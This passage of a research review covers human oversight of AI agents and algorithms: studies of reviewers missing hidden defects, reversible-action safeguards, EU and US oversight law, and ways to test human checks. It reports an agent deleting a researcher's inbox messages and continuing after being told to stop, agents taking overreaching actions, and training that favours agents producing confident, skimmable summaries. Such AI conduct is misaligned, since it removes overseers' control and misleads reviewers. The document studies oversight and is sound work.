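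*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a coding agent's code passes its tests but is wrong. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with the agent. Its code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed in two, and in the other two passed the checks supplied with the task but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

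Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, for example by running the code or asking the agent to review it, but these extra checks often could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

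In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never examined a risk connected with the task's requirements. In five they tested the wrong risk, in another five they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The main difficulty is therefore working out what to check, and asking reviewers to do more checks would not solve it.

People who fixed a hidden defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. They also spent a larger share of that time without typing, probably because they were reading and thinking. An employer who measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could wrongly conclude that some of the best reviewers were idle.

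Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Participants recognised the defect more often, though they were no more likely to check than before. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and one participant began to suspect that the tasks contained traps. Such feedback is harder to get at work, where a hidden defect may take months to surface.

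Seeing a failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure. If the effect is real, people supervising a reliable agent would rarely benefit from the added alertness, because the agent's failures may be hundreds of tasks apart.

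### A scientist and a team of agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) studied supervision during real scientific work. One scientist directed a team of AI agents through three experiments at a US national laboratory, totalling more than 50 hours. A lead agent assigned work to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and wrote reports. An AI-based audit later reviewed the messages to determine who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

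The scientist caught 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the specialist agents' errors in the three experiments. These figures exclude errors by the lead agent, which introduced more than any other participant. Of all the errors that anyone corrected, the scientist caught 20, 9 and 18 per cent.

None of these is a catch rate as defined earlier, because the audit could not count errors that nobody noticed. The scientist's share could also be low because the agents caught many errors first, rather than because the scientist was careless. The audit covered only one scientist, and when people checked a sample of its reconstructions in full, they confirmed between 62 and 86 per cent of them.

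In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements that could be as little as 0.01 millimetres apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements were still falling on a 0.05-millimetre grid, and one of the agents then found and fixed the fault in the code. The agents had checked what the software was supposed to do rather than what the instrument had done. In another case, the scientist noticed that the software had fitted directions to data with no valid peaks.

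The scientist also made between five and nine errors in each experiment, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten, and the agents caught nearly all of them. They did so mostly by comparing what the scientist said with files or calibration data, whereas the scientist's best catches depended on knowing what a plausible result looks like.

### Does experience improve supervision?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents erodes the skills people need to supervise them, and they describe how the agents could make this worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. Tired supervisors approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could favour agents that produce them, even if no developer intends it. Those summaries would then make careful review less likely.

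They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because explanations rely on the user's critical abilities, which heavy use of AI weakens. They want organisations to schedule breaks, rotate supervisors between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI.

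Anthropic's usage data suggest a more optimistic view. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which the company published in February 2026, reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among the most experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. In this report's terms, they moved from in the loop to on the loop. They may have learned that approving each step wastes their attention, and that it works better to let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

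Research outside Anthropic offers some support for this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2 per cent of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. But the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, who were also experienced, rarely watched agents closely enough to do so. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an agent taking unusually long. Some also found that correcting an agent midway didn't work well and that they had to start again.

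Anthropic counted how often people intervened, while Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with how well people judge. Users might interrupt more because they have become better at spotting trouble, or because they are giving the agent harder tasks on which it goes wrong more often. People who dislike working this way may also have stopped using the product, so its experienced users may have differed from its new ones from the start. To tell whether the interruptions were timely, researchers would need to know what the agent was about to do and which errors users let pass.

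The evidence that supervision erodes skill is also thin. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews said their coding was getting rusty, and a developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even changing a font size took a long time in code they hadn't written. These accounts are plausible but anecdotal. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but this does not show that programmers lose the ability to review code. Passi co-wrote both that paper and the interview study, so the two are not fully independent. None of the studies in this section followed the same supervisors for months.

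The hidden-defect experiment gives some reason to doubt both views. Frequent users of agents should have done worse if using them had badly damaged their judgement, and better if it had taught them where to look. They did neither, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Programming skill did predict success, so Mitchell and colleagues' advice to keep practising is sensible even if the erosion turns out to be slow.

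Interruption works best on errors that are visible and unfold slowly, such as an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program. It offers little protection against hidden defects. It can also come too late. In Yan's account, a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued when told to stop. AISI's staff could have stopped their agents but took three days to notice a problem.

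### Asking only before an action that cannot be undone

One response is to require approval only for actions that cannot be undone. If an agent edits a document and the old version is saved, the user can review the actual change later, along with other edits. If the agent is about to wipe a disk, a later review would come too late. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, five of them irreversible, and its user has an hour for approvals. Reviewing every action would leave about seven seconds for each, while reviewing only the irreversible ones would leave 12 minutes for each. If reviewers tire as Turan describes, the user would also be fresher for those five decisions.

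Irreversible harm is common in reported cases. Zhong and colleagues found that the loss was wholly or partly permanent in 40 per cent of the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered what was lost. Recovery was easy in 31 per cent of these cases and took substantial effort in the rest.

Whether an action is reversible depends partly on the system around it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that makes more actions reversible. When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS holds the change separately and leaves the original intact until the user accepts it. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and undo it. But it asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a password leak.

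For example, an agent might build a program that includes a malicious component from the internet. An ordinary approval prompt would show the user only a routine build command. With YoloFS, the command runs without a prompt, but when the component tries to read the user's private login key, the system pauses and shows the user which file is involved. The user then has to decide whether a build needs that key, which is much easier than guessing what a command might do.

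Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agents like part of the task, so they left them for the user's final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the same rate as without it, and needed less input from the user.

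Holding changes back gives users more time to review them but doesn't ensure that they will use it well. Participants in the hidden-defect experiment also did a final review of work they could still change, and they missed most of the defects. A correction can also come too late, such as when a colleague has already made a decision after reading a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. In about 10 per cent of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed it only later.

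What people consider safe also isn't always reversible. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1 per cent of respondents said they were more likely to grant an agent permission if it could only read. That is reasonable for most files, but if a file contains a secret, reading it can't be undone. Many respondents recognised this, and 61.7 per cent said they would never let an agent see sensitive data.

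A system that asks the user only about irreversible actions has to identify them, and it can misclassify them with high confidence. Yan built a separate system that used an AI model to sort agents' tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the system failed to block 14 per cent of the tools the rule should have blocked. Sending the model's low-confidence classifications to the user reduced this only to 11 per cent, because the model had made most of the errors with high confidence.

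For reversible actions, Yan suggests, but did not test, a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo the action. This replaces required approval with a limited time to object, so its safety depends on how well the undo works.

People can wrongly approve an irreversible action even when prompts are rare. In Yan's experiment, one of the agent's overreaching actions was to permanently delete an old work timesheet. Of the people who saw a prompt for it, 35 per cent approved the deletion in the group that decided every action, 36 per cent in the group with the AI model and 59 per cent in the group with their own rules. The participants had nothing at stake, and some may have thought the file useless. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear whether the user can reverse an action, and separate what the agent is allowed to do from what the user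 intended.

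## What laws and policies require, and what evidence they ask for

Laws on human oversight mostly give a person the power to overrule an AI system, but rarely require evidence that people use this power well. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty-three were passed or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten were manuals, court rulings and similar documents about the Allegheny County hotline's tool and the risk scores used in US criminal justice.

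Green found the policies by searching for recent laws on AI and privacy, academic and press coverage, and documents from the tools' vendors and managers. The sample was not random, so it cannot be used to estimate how common each kind of policy is. The search also predates the final version of the EU's AI Act.

Twenty of the policies, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Twelve of these explicitly let people ask for a human to reconsider such a decision. Another fourteen policies stress human discretion. For example, the company behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, says staff should override its score when their professional judgement differs. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it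 works and weigh all the relevant information.

### Two flaws

Green argues that most research finds people unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Other studies found that automation bias persisted even after people were trained and told to check the machine's output.

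Later evidence suggests this verdict is too sweeping. Nearly nine in ten of the radiologists' overrides at Northwell corrected a mistake, while most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than their tool. These results still support Green's main complaint, because they vary too much for lawmakers to assume that a human check will work in a new setting.

The other flaw is that a promise of human oversight can make a bad algorithm seem acceptable and shift responsibility from an agency's leaders to its staff. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker-sorting algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the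 time.

With a system that inaccurate, even if reviewers rejected 90 per cent of the wrong matches and accepted every right one, about 70 per cent of the matches they accepted would still be wrong.

### Evidence before adoption

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm is, which Green believes is true of police facial recognition. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that need little discretion mostly by itself. People would decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

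Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would test the combination, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would publish the results and a plan for later monitoring, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the arrangement. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

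Several of the 41 policies, including Canada's and Washington State's, required an assessment of the algorithm's accuracy and fairness, but none required a test, before an agency adopted the algorithm, of how well people worked with it.

Laboratory tests may not predict how people perform at work. Reviewers could pass a test but miss an error that occurs once a year, and caseworkers could fail because the test leaves out what they hear on the phone, which is their main advantage. This is a good reason to add a small field trial, like the one Grimon and Mills ran in Colorado, but not to skip testing.

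The proposal also requires more evidence for a new algorithm than for existing practice. If judges are worse than a tool at predicting who will miss court, leaving these decisions to them alone while researchers gather evidence could also do harm. Green rightly replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can consider other reforms instead of keeping things as they are, but those reforms would need evidence too.

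Public review may also come too late. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, points out that US agencies usually invite formal comments only after finalising their plans. It adds that the standard 30 days may be too short to examine a system that took years to develop.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

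The AI Act's main rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Article 14 mostly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page contains the following duties:

| Duty | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use | A capability |
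| Aim oversight at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | An aim, with no level to reach |
| Match oversight measures to the risk, autonomy and context, and build them in or identify them for the organisation using the system | A capability, or instructions for creating one |
| Enable overseers to understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions | A capability |
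| Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | A capability |
| Enable overseers to interpret the output correctly | A capability |
| Enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse the output | A capability |
| Enable overseers to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A capability |
| For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, have two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | An action in every case |

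None of these duties requires a measured result. The first comes closest with the word "effectively", since a regulator could argue that reviewers who miss most of a system's errors are not overseeing it effectively. But Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors and no limit on harmful overrides, and it does not require anyone to measure either. A provider might try to meet the duty on automation bias with an on-screen warning, even if the warning had no effect on reviewers' decisions.

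The duty to provide a safe way to stop the system is more concrete, and compliance could be tested before release. This duty matters most for physical systems such as Waymo's cars, which have stopped in traffic while waiting for a person's answer.

The two-person rule is the strictest, but it is less useful if both people tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly accepts 20 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent will get past both. If the same faces fool both of them, up to 20 per cent could. The rule also does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do great harm, if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

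The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists separate duties for the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation using the system. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk. These duties address some common reasons human checks fail, but an organisation could document the training and authority it gave its overseers without knowing how many errors they catch.

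Deployers must generally keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. If the logs record what the reviewer did, researchers could use them to study overrides. But an event that happens once in five years on average has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in six months of logs.

More specific requirements could still come from technical standards or official guidance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, directs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying these articles. Spain's AI agency already has a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14.

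### When the high-risk duties apply

The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. For systems that the Act lists by use, including many in hiring, credit and education, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier of the original dates, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

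Most systems already on the market by the new dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. For example, an employer could keep using an older hiring tool that never had to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so there is no evidence on whether they improve human checks.

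### Decisions made "solely" by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If an exception allows such a decision, they are entitled to safeguards, which can include the right to ask for a human to reconsider it.

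Taken literally, the word "solely" gives organisations a way around the rule. If a bank has an employee click "approve" on every decision its software makes, it can argue that the decisions are no longer solely automated. The applicant could then lose the right to ask for a proper human review, even though the employee paid little attention to the decision.

European data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's regulator says that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. According to Green, both also warn that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The rate of agreement is a poor test, because the Northwell radiologists nearly always agreed with their AI but were usually right when they disagreed.

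In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Having a person at the lender make the final decision therefore does not necessarily take the process outside Article 22. The court's test covers whether the score in effect determined the decision, but not whether the person would have noticed if the score was wrong.

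Some American courts have accepted human discretion more readily. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing if they used their own discretion, and required a list of warnings to accompany the scores. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

Green finds this reasoning circular. There is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change a sentence, and a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The court was worried about the tool's errors and biases, but relied on judges being able to recognise them.

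The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. White & Case reported that the proposals were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendment took effect.

### Rules in Canada and the United States

Under the 2021 version of Canada's directive on automated decisions, when a federal decision is likely to have a high or very high impact, people must intervene at specific points and a human must make the final decision. This rules out full automation, but a human who always accepts the algorithm's recommendation would still be making the final decision.

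The US states of Washington and Colorado use broader wording, requiring "meaningful human review" when public agencies use facial recognition in decisions with serious effects. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote in 2025 that Connecticut's privacy law lets consumers opt out of solely automated decisions with legal effects, which makes it more like the GDPR.

The US also has an older protection that applies whatever technology an agency uses. When an agency refuses or cuts someone's public benefits, due process generally entitles that person to notice, an explanation and a hearing before a human officer. The hearing suits cases with missing facts, because the person can supply them directly and the officer doesn't have to notice unprompted that something is wrong.

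Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that agencies often fail to meet these requirements when they use algorithms. Applicants rarely have a lawyer and may not be able to find out how the system reached its decision. Hearing officers often defer to the algorithm, or cannot reach a different decision because it has replaced the other criteria. For example, if an agency's rules base hours of home care on a score alone, an officer who thinks someone needs more hours may have no legal basis for awarding them.

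### What makes oversight real

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight as meaningful only if it improves the system's decisions, a standard higher than Article 14 clearly requires. The document offers no legal interpretation, so it does not change what the law requires.

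The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The first three resemble the preconditions for a working check at the start of this report. The fourth covers the case where a reviewer has the evidence, time and authority to stop an error but is working towards a different goal.

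Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often sent them debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers rewarded volume over accuracy. In Poland, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups, but some managers discouraged or banned overrides.

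The EDPS also cites experiments by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. Better explanations or more time would not help much if reviewers saw the unfairness and accepted it because it suited their employer.

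The EDPS wants regular external audits and standard measures of how well people detect and correct errors, to find out whether oversight works. It cites an audit of VioGén, Spain's tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the tool's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. This rate warrants further investigation but does not prove that the police were careless.

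Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want oversight to begin earlier, when an agency is deciding whether to use AI at all, and to include the people it will affect. Benefit recipients can notice errors that staff would miss, such as when software links their application to a stranger's file. Agencies should also state whether staff can replace the system's decision or only adjust it within a margin, and should track when staff do either.

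These recommendations are sensible but largely untested. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research does not show which kinds of oversight work best for public benefits or what training reviewers need.

### Reasons for human review besides accuracy

Defenders of human review argue that it has purposes besides accuracy. Green, though critical of oversight policies, cites the argument that treating people as individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. This argument is most convincing when values conflict, as they did for the parole board considering a prisoner with a dying parent.

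Another reason for human review is dignity. Green cites studies in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and felt that being evaluated by an algorithm was dehumanising. Human review can also let people answer the case against them, ask for reasons and hold a person accountable, though that person may become a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for a system they did not control.

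A signature alone does not provide these benefits. If a doctor spends 1.2 seconds refusing a claim, as ProPublica reported of Cigna, the patient gets no hearing and little respect. An organisation that defends human review on these grounds can still test it, even when nobody knows which decision was right. It can check whether reviewers read what the person submitted, can explain the decision in their own words, and have the power to change it.

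Human review for the sake of dignity can also reduce accuracy. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, full review gave 37 more people a wrong decision. Many people might accept this for prison sentences, but fewer would for cancer scans, where patients mainly want the right diagnosis. Green cites an argument against a general right to a human decision, and whether to require one seems to depend on what is being decided.

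Letting the system decide, and guaranteeing a human hearing to anyone who objects, would avoid some of this cost. But someone who wrongly loses a benefit may be too ill to appeal. A reviewer who had to look at the case before payments stopped would protect that person better.

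## Ways of testing the human check, and who uses them

Few laws require organisations to measure how well people catch an AI's errors, but there are established ways to do it. The right test depends on the person's role. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three roles, in increasing order of difficulty: handover, error detection and synergy. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails, and a drill can test that. Testing error detection requires cases where the AI is known to be wrong. Synergy is another name for complementarity, so testing it also requires results for the person alone and the AI alone.

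### Why an override rate proves nothing

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers change. In an invented example, reviewers at each of two hospitals override 100 of 10,000 outputs, a rate of 1%.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors before review | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors the reviewers corrected | 80 | 90 |
| Correct outputs the reviewers spoiled | 20 | 10 |
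| Total overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Errors left after review | 40 | 920 |

Hospital A has a good AI and careful reviewers, who catch 80 per cent of its errors. Hospital B has a much worse AI and inattentive reviewers, who catch 9 per cent. Both hospitals would report an override rate of 1 per cent, although patients at Hospital B are left with 23 times as many errors.

A high rate is just as ambiguous, since reviewers may be correcting a bad AI's mistakes or overturning a good AI's correct answers. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, but the rate alone can't show what changed. To tell the two hospitals apart, someone would have to find the right answers in cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI.

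### How many errors a test needs

Suppose an organisation thinks its reviewers catch about 80 per cent of the AI's errors and wants to estimate this catch rate, *c*, to within 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The number of errors it needs is roughly

1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / 0.1² = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01 ≈ 62

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of an estimate that gives 95 per cent confidence. If the AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, finding 62 errors will take about 6,200 cases. Someone other than the reviewer must establish the right answer in all 6,200, because an error that the reviewer missed looks like a correct output in the records. Halving the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 246 errors, or 24,600 cases.

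This gives only an average across all reviewers and kinds of error. An organisation that wanted an equally precise figure for each of 20 reviewers would need 1,240 errors. The numbers become impractical for rare edge cases. If one kind of case turns up once in a thousand and the AI gets a fifth of them wrong, finding 62 errors of that kind would take about 310,000 cases.

Harmful overrides are easier to measure because correct outputs are plentiful. Estimating a harmful override rate near 1 per cent to within half a percentage point takes about 1,520 correct outputs.

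### Seeded errors

An organisation can avoid the wait by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. If 2.9 per cent of cases contained a seeded error, reviewers would see 62 of them in about 2,140 cases, and the organisation would already know the right answers.

Airports routinely test security screeners with a procedure called threat image projection. While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, the system occasionally adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictitious. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture; otherwise, staff search the bag. In the UK, regulations cover the procedure. QinetiQ, the contractor that produced *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat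 Image Projection (TIP)*, has supported it there for over 20 years and checks the quality of the images for the authorities.

The largest study of how well this works is probably *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, which analysed almost 1.2 million inserted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. About 100 inserted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone's job. As scores rose and became more alike, the number of images needed to tell screeners apart increased from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last.

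The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on inserted images also did better on these tests, but they found 79 per cent of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for inserted images. A reviewer's score on seeded errors can therefore overstate how many real errors they would catch.

One reason may be that some inserted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images from a large European airport. In about one image in six, the threat was oddly aligned with the other objects. For example, a bomb might lie at an angle to a neatly placed laptop and belt. They estimate that without these flaws, screeners at that airport would have missed 12.8 per cent of the inserted threats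 instead of 11.7 per cent. Visible flaws therefore seem to explain only a little of why it is hard to make a seeded test realistic. Screeners may also learn to recognise images they have seen before.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and airports insert threats partly to counter this. Screeners who see a fictitious bomb or gun in about one bag in 35 may therefore be more alert than they would be without these tests. A hospital that seeded errors for a month and then stopped could not assume that its catch rate would stay the same.

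Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms, because the system recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected. Many of those bags contained oversized bottles of liquid or electronics that passengers had failed to unpack. Inserting complete images of harmless bags would solve this problem. A test of people checking an AI should likewise include outputs known to be correct, to measure how often people make harmful overrides.

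This study tested people searching by themselves, not checking an AI, because its X-ray machines did not detect explosives automatically. But the method also suits automated systems. Maguire and Dunn evaluated it for the US Federal Aviation Administration on the CTX 5000, a baggage scanner that detects explosives automatically. A hospital could similarly take an old scan with a known clot, attach a false "no clot" result and put it in a radiologist's queue. It would need to remove the fake case before anyone acted on it.

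Seeding tests reviewers only on errors that someone has thought of and, like most laboratory experiments, rarely tests whether they would look for facts that aren't on the screen. Covert tests offer a partial solution. An agency could have an actor apply for a benefit with an incomplete file, answer the phone if a caseworker calls, and supply the missing fact only if asked.

### Adjudicating disagreements

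Organisations can also learn from natural errors by having experts rule on cases where the reviewer and the AI disagreed. Northwell Health did this for its lung-clot scans, through what it calls an AI Quality Oversight Process.

According to Carey, radiologists had to use a fixed field in their report to record whether they saw a clot. Software compared this field with the report's wording, and people checked any mismatch. After the experts ruled, the hospital corrected the patient's report if necessary, so the test could help the patients whose scans were in it.

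Adjudication takes little expert time because experts review only the scans on which the radiologist and the AI disagree. In the version of the analysis that Carey describes, that was 708 of 32,501 scans. Adjudication can't find clots that both missed. If there were 100 of these, a random sample of 1,000 agreements would contain only about three. A hospital could find more by reviewing the scans it considers riskiest, such as those of patients who return within a month, and adding a smaller random sample to estimate the overall rate.

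Adjudicators can also be biased, especially if they know which answer came from a colleague. Hiding the source would help, as would sending some cases to two adjudicators to see how often they disagree.

### Running the AI unseen

An organisation can run an AI on real cases without showing its output to the people deciding them, then compare both sets of answers with each other and, where possible, with the correct answers. This shows how the people and the AI each perform independently. If the organisation then shows people the AI's output, it can also measure how their decisions change.

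The mammography trial ScreenTrustCAD used a related method. Researchers can also run the AI on old cases, as they did when they compared an approved AI's readings of lung scans with radiologists' existing reports.

In that comparison, the AI found clots that radiologists had missed. If it had run on new patients with its output hidden, some would have gone untreated even though the AI had found their clots. A hospital can reduce this harm by showing radiologists the AI's answer as soon as they have recorded their own. It could do this for a random 5 per cent of scans to keep measuring how radiologists perform without help.

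People can defer to an AI's output or wrongly override it only once they see it, so comparing their decisions with a hidden AI's doesn't test the human check. The comparison also works poorly when a decision changes the outcome, as in bail cases.

### Randomly leaving out the review

The most direct test is to assign cases at random, sending some to a reviewer and letting the AI's decision take effect in the others. Any difference in later errors or harm is then due to the review or to chance. This test also captures effects that a catch rate leaves out, such as harm from waiting for a reviewer.

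The Colorado and Dane County trials randomised whether people received the AI's advice, but people decided every case. The Swedish MASAI trial came closer to testing the human check, because one radiologist instead of two read most scans in its AI group. This tested whether the hospitals could manage with less human review, but not with none.

Organisations understandably hesitate to go further. The law may require a person to decide, and few hospitals would let software alone diagnose cancer for an experiment. A random test is easier to defend when errors are mild and reversible, as with sorting routine documents, or when the organisation already plans to drop the review.

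Such a test also needs many cases. Suppose the AI is wrong in 3 per cent of cases and review reduces this to 2 per cent. An organisation would need about 3,800 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the result would be an average, which could easily make a reviewer who prevented one disaster a year seem useless.

### Staged release in Utah

Staged release starts with a strict human check and relaxes it as evidence accumulates. Utah is using this approach with an AI that prescribes acne treatments, and Nolla Health is running the pilot. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults can get topical treatments through an app. The AI chooses from preapproved treatments using photographs of the face and clinical data, and does not treat severe acne. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

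Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the stages depend on how many patients have used the service. The table's last column assumes that each patient gets one prescription and that the physician notices every serious error.

| Patients | What the physician does | Serious error rate still possible if the physician has found none |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | Up to 3 per cent |
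| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Up to 0.6 per cent by the end |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column gives the highest error rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no errors. These rates are too low if physicians miss some errors. After 100 patients without a detected error, the rate of serious errors could be as high as 3.7 per cent if physicians catch 80 per cent of them, and almost 15 per cent if they catch only 20 per cent.

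An inattentive physician can therefore make the AI look safer and help justify less supervision. Suppose the AI makes five serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions. A physician who catches four will agree with the AI 96 per cent of the time, while a physician who catches only one will agree 99 per cent of the time. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its AI's recommendations in real cases. This is encouraging, but its value as evidence depends on whether the clinicians made up their own minds before seeing the recommendations.

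Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies' public reports should compare how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and with each other. This is sensible, because two good doctors may choose different creams for the same patient. But the comparison is fair only if the reviewer hasn't seen the AI's choice. Even when the rates are equal, the AI's choices can be more harmful, for example if the doctors differ over two suitable creams while the AI recommends one the patient is allergic to.

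The office also expects these reports to give the results that triggered each change of stage. Publishing the required results beforehand would be even better, because nobody could then relax the requirements after seeing the data.

### What Utah's earlier pilot shows

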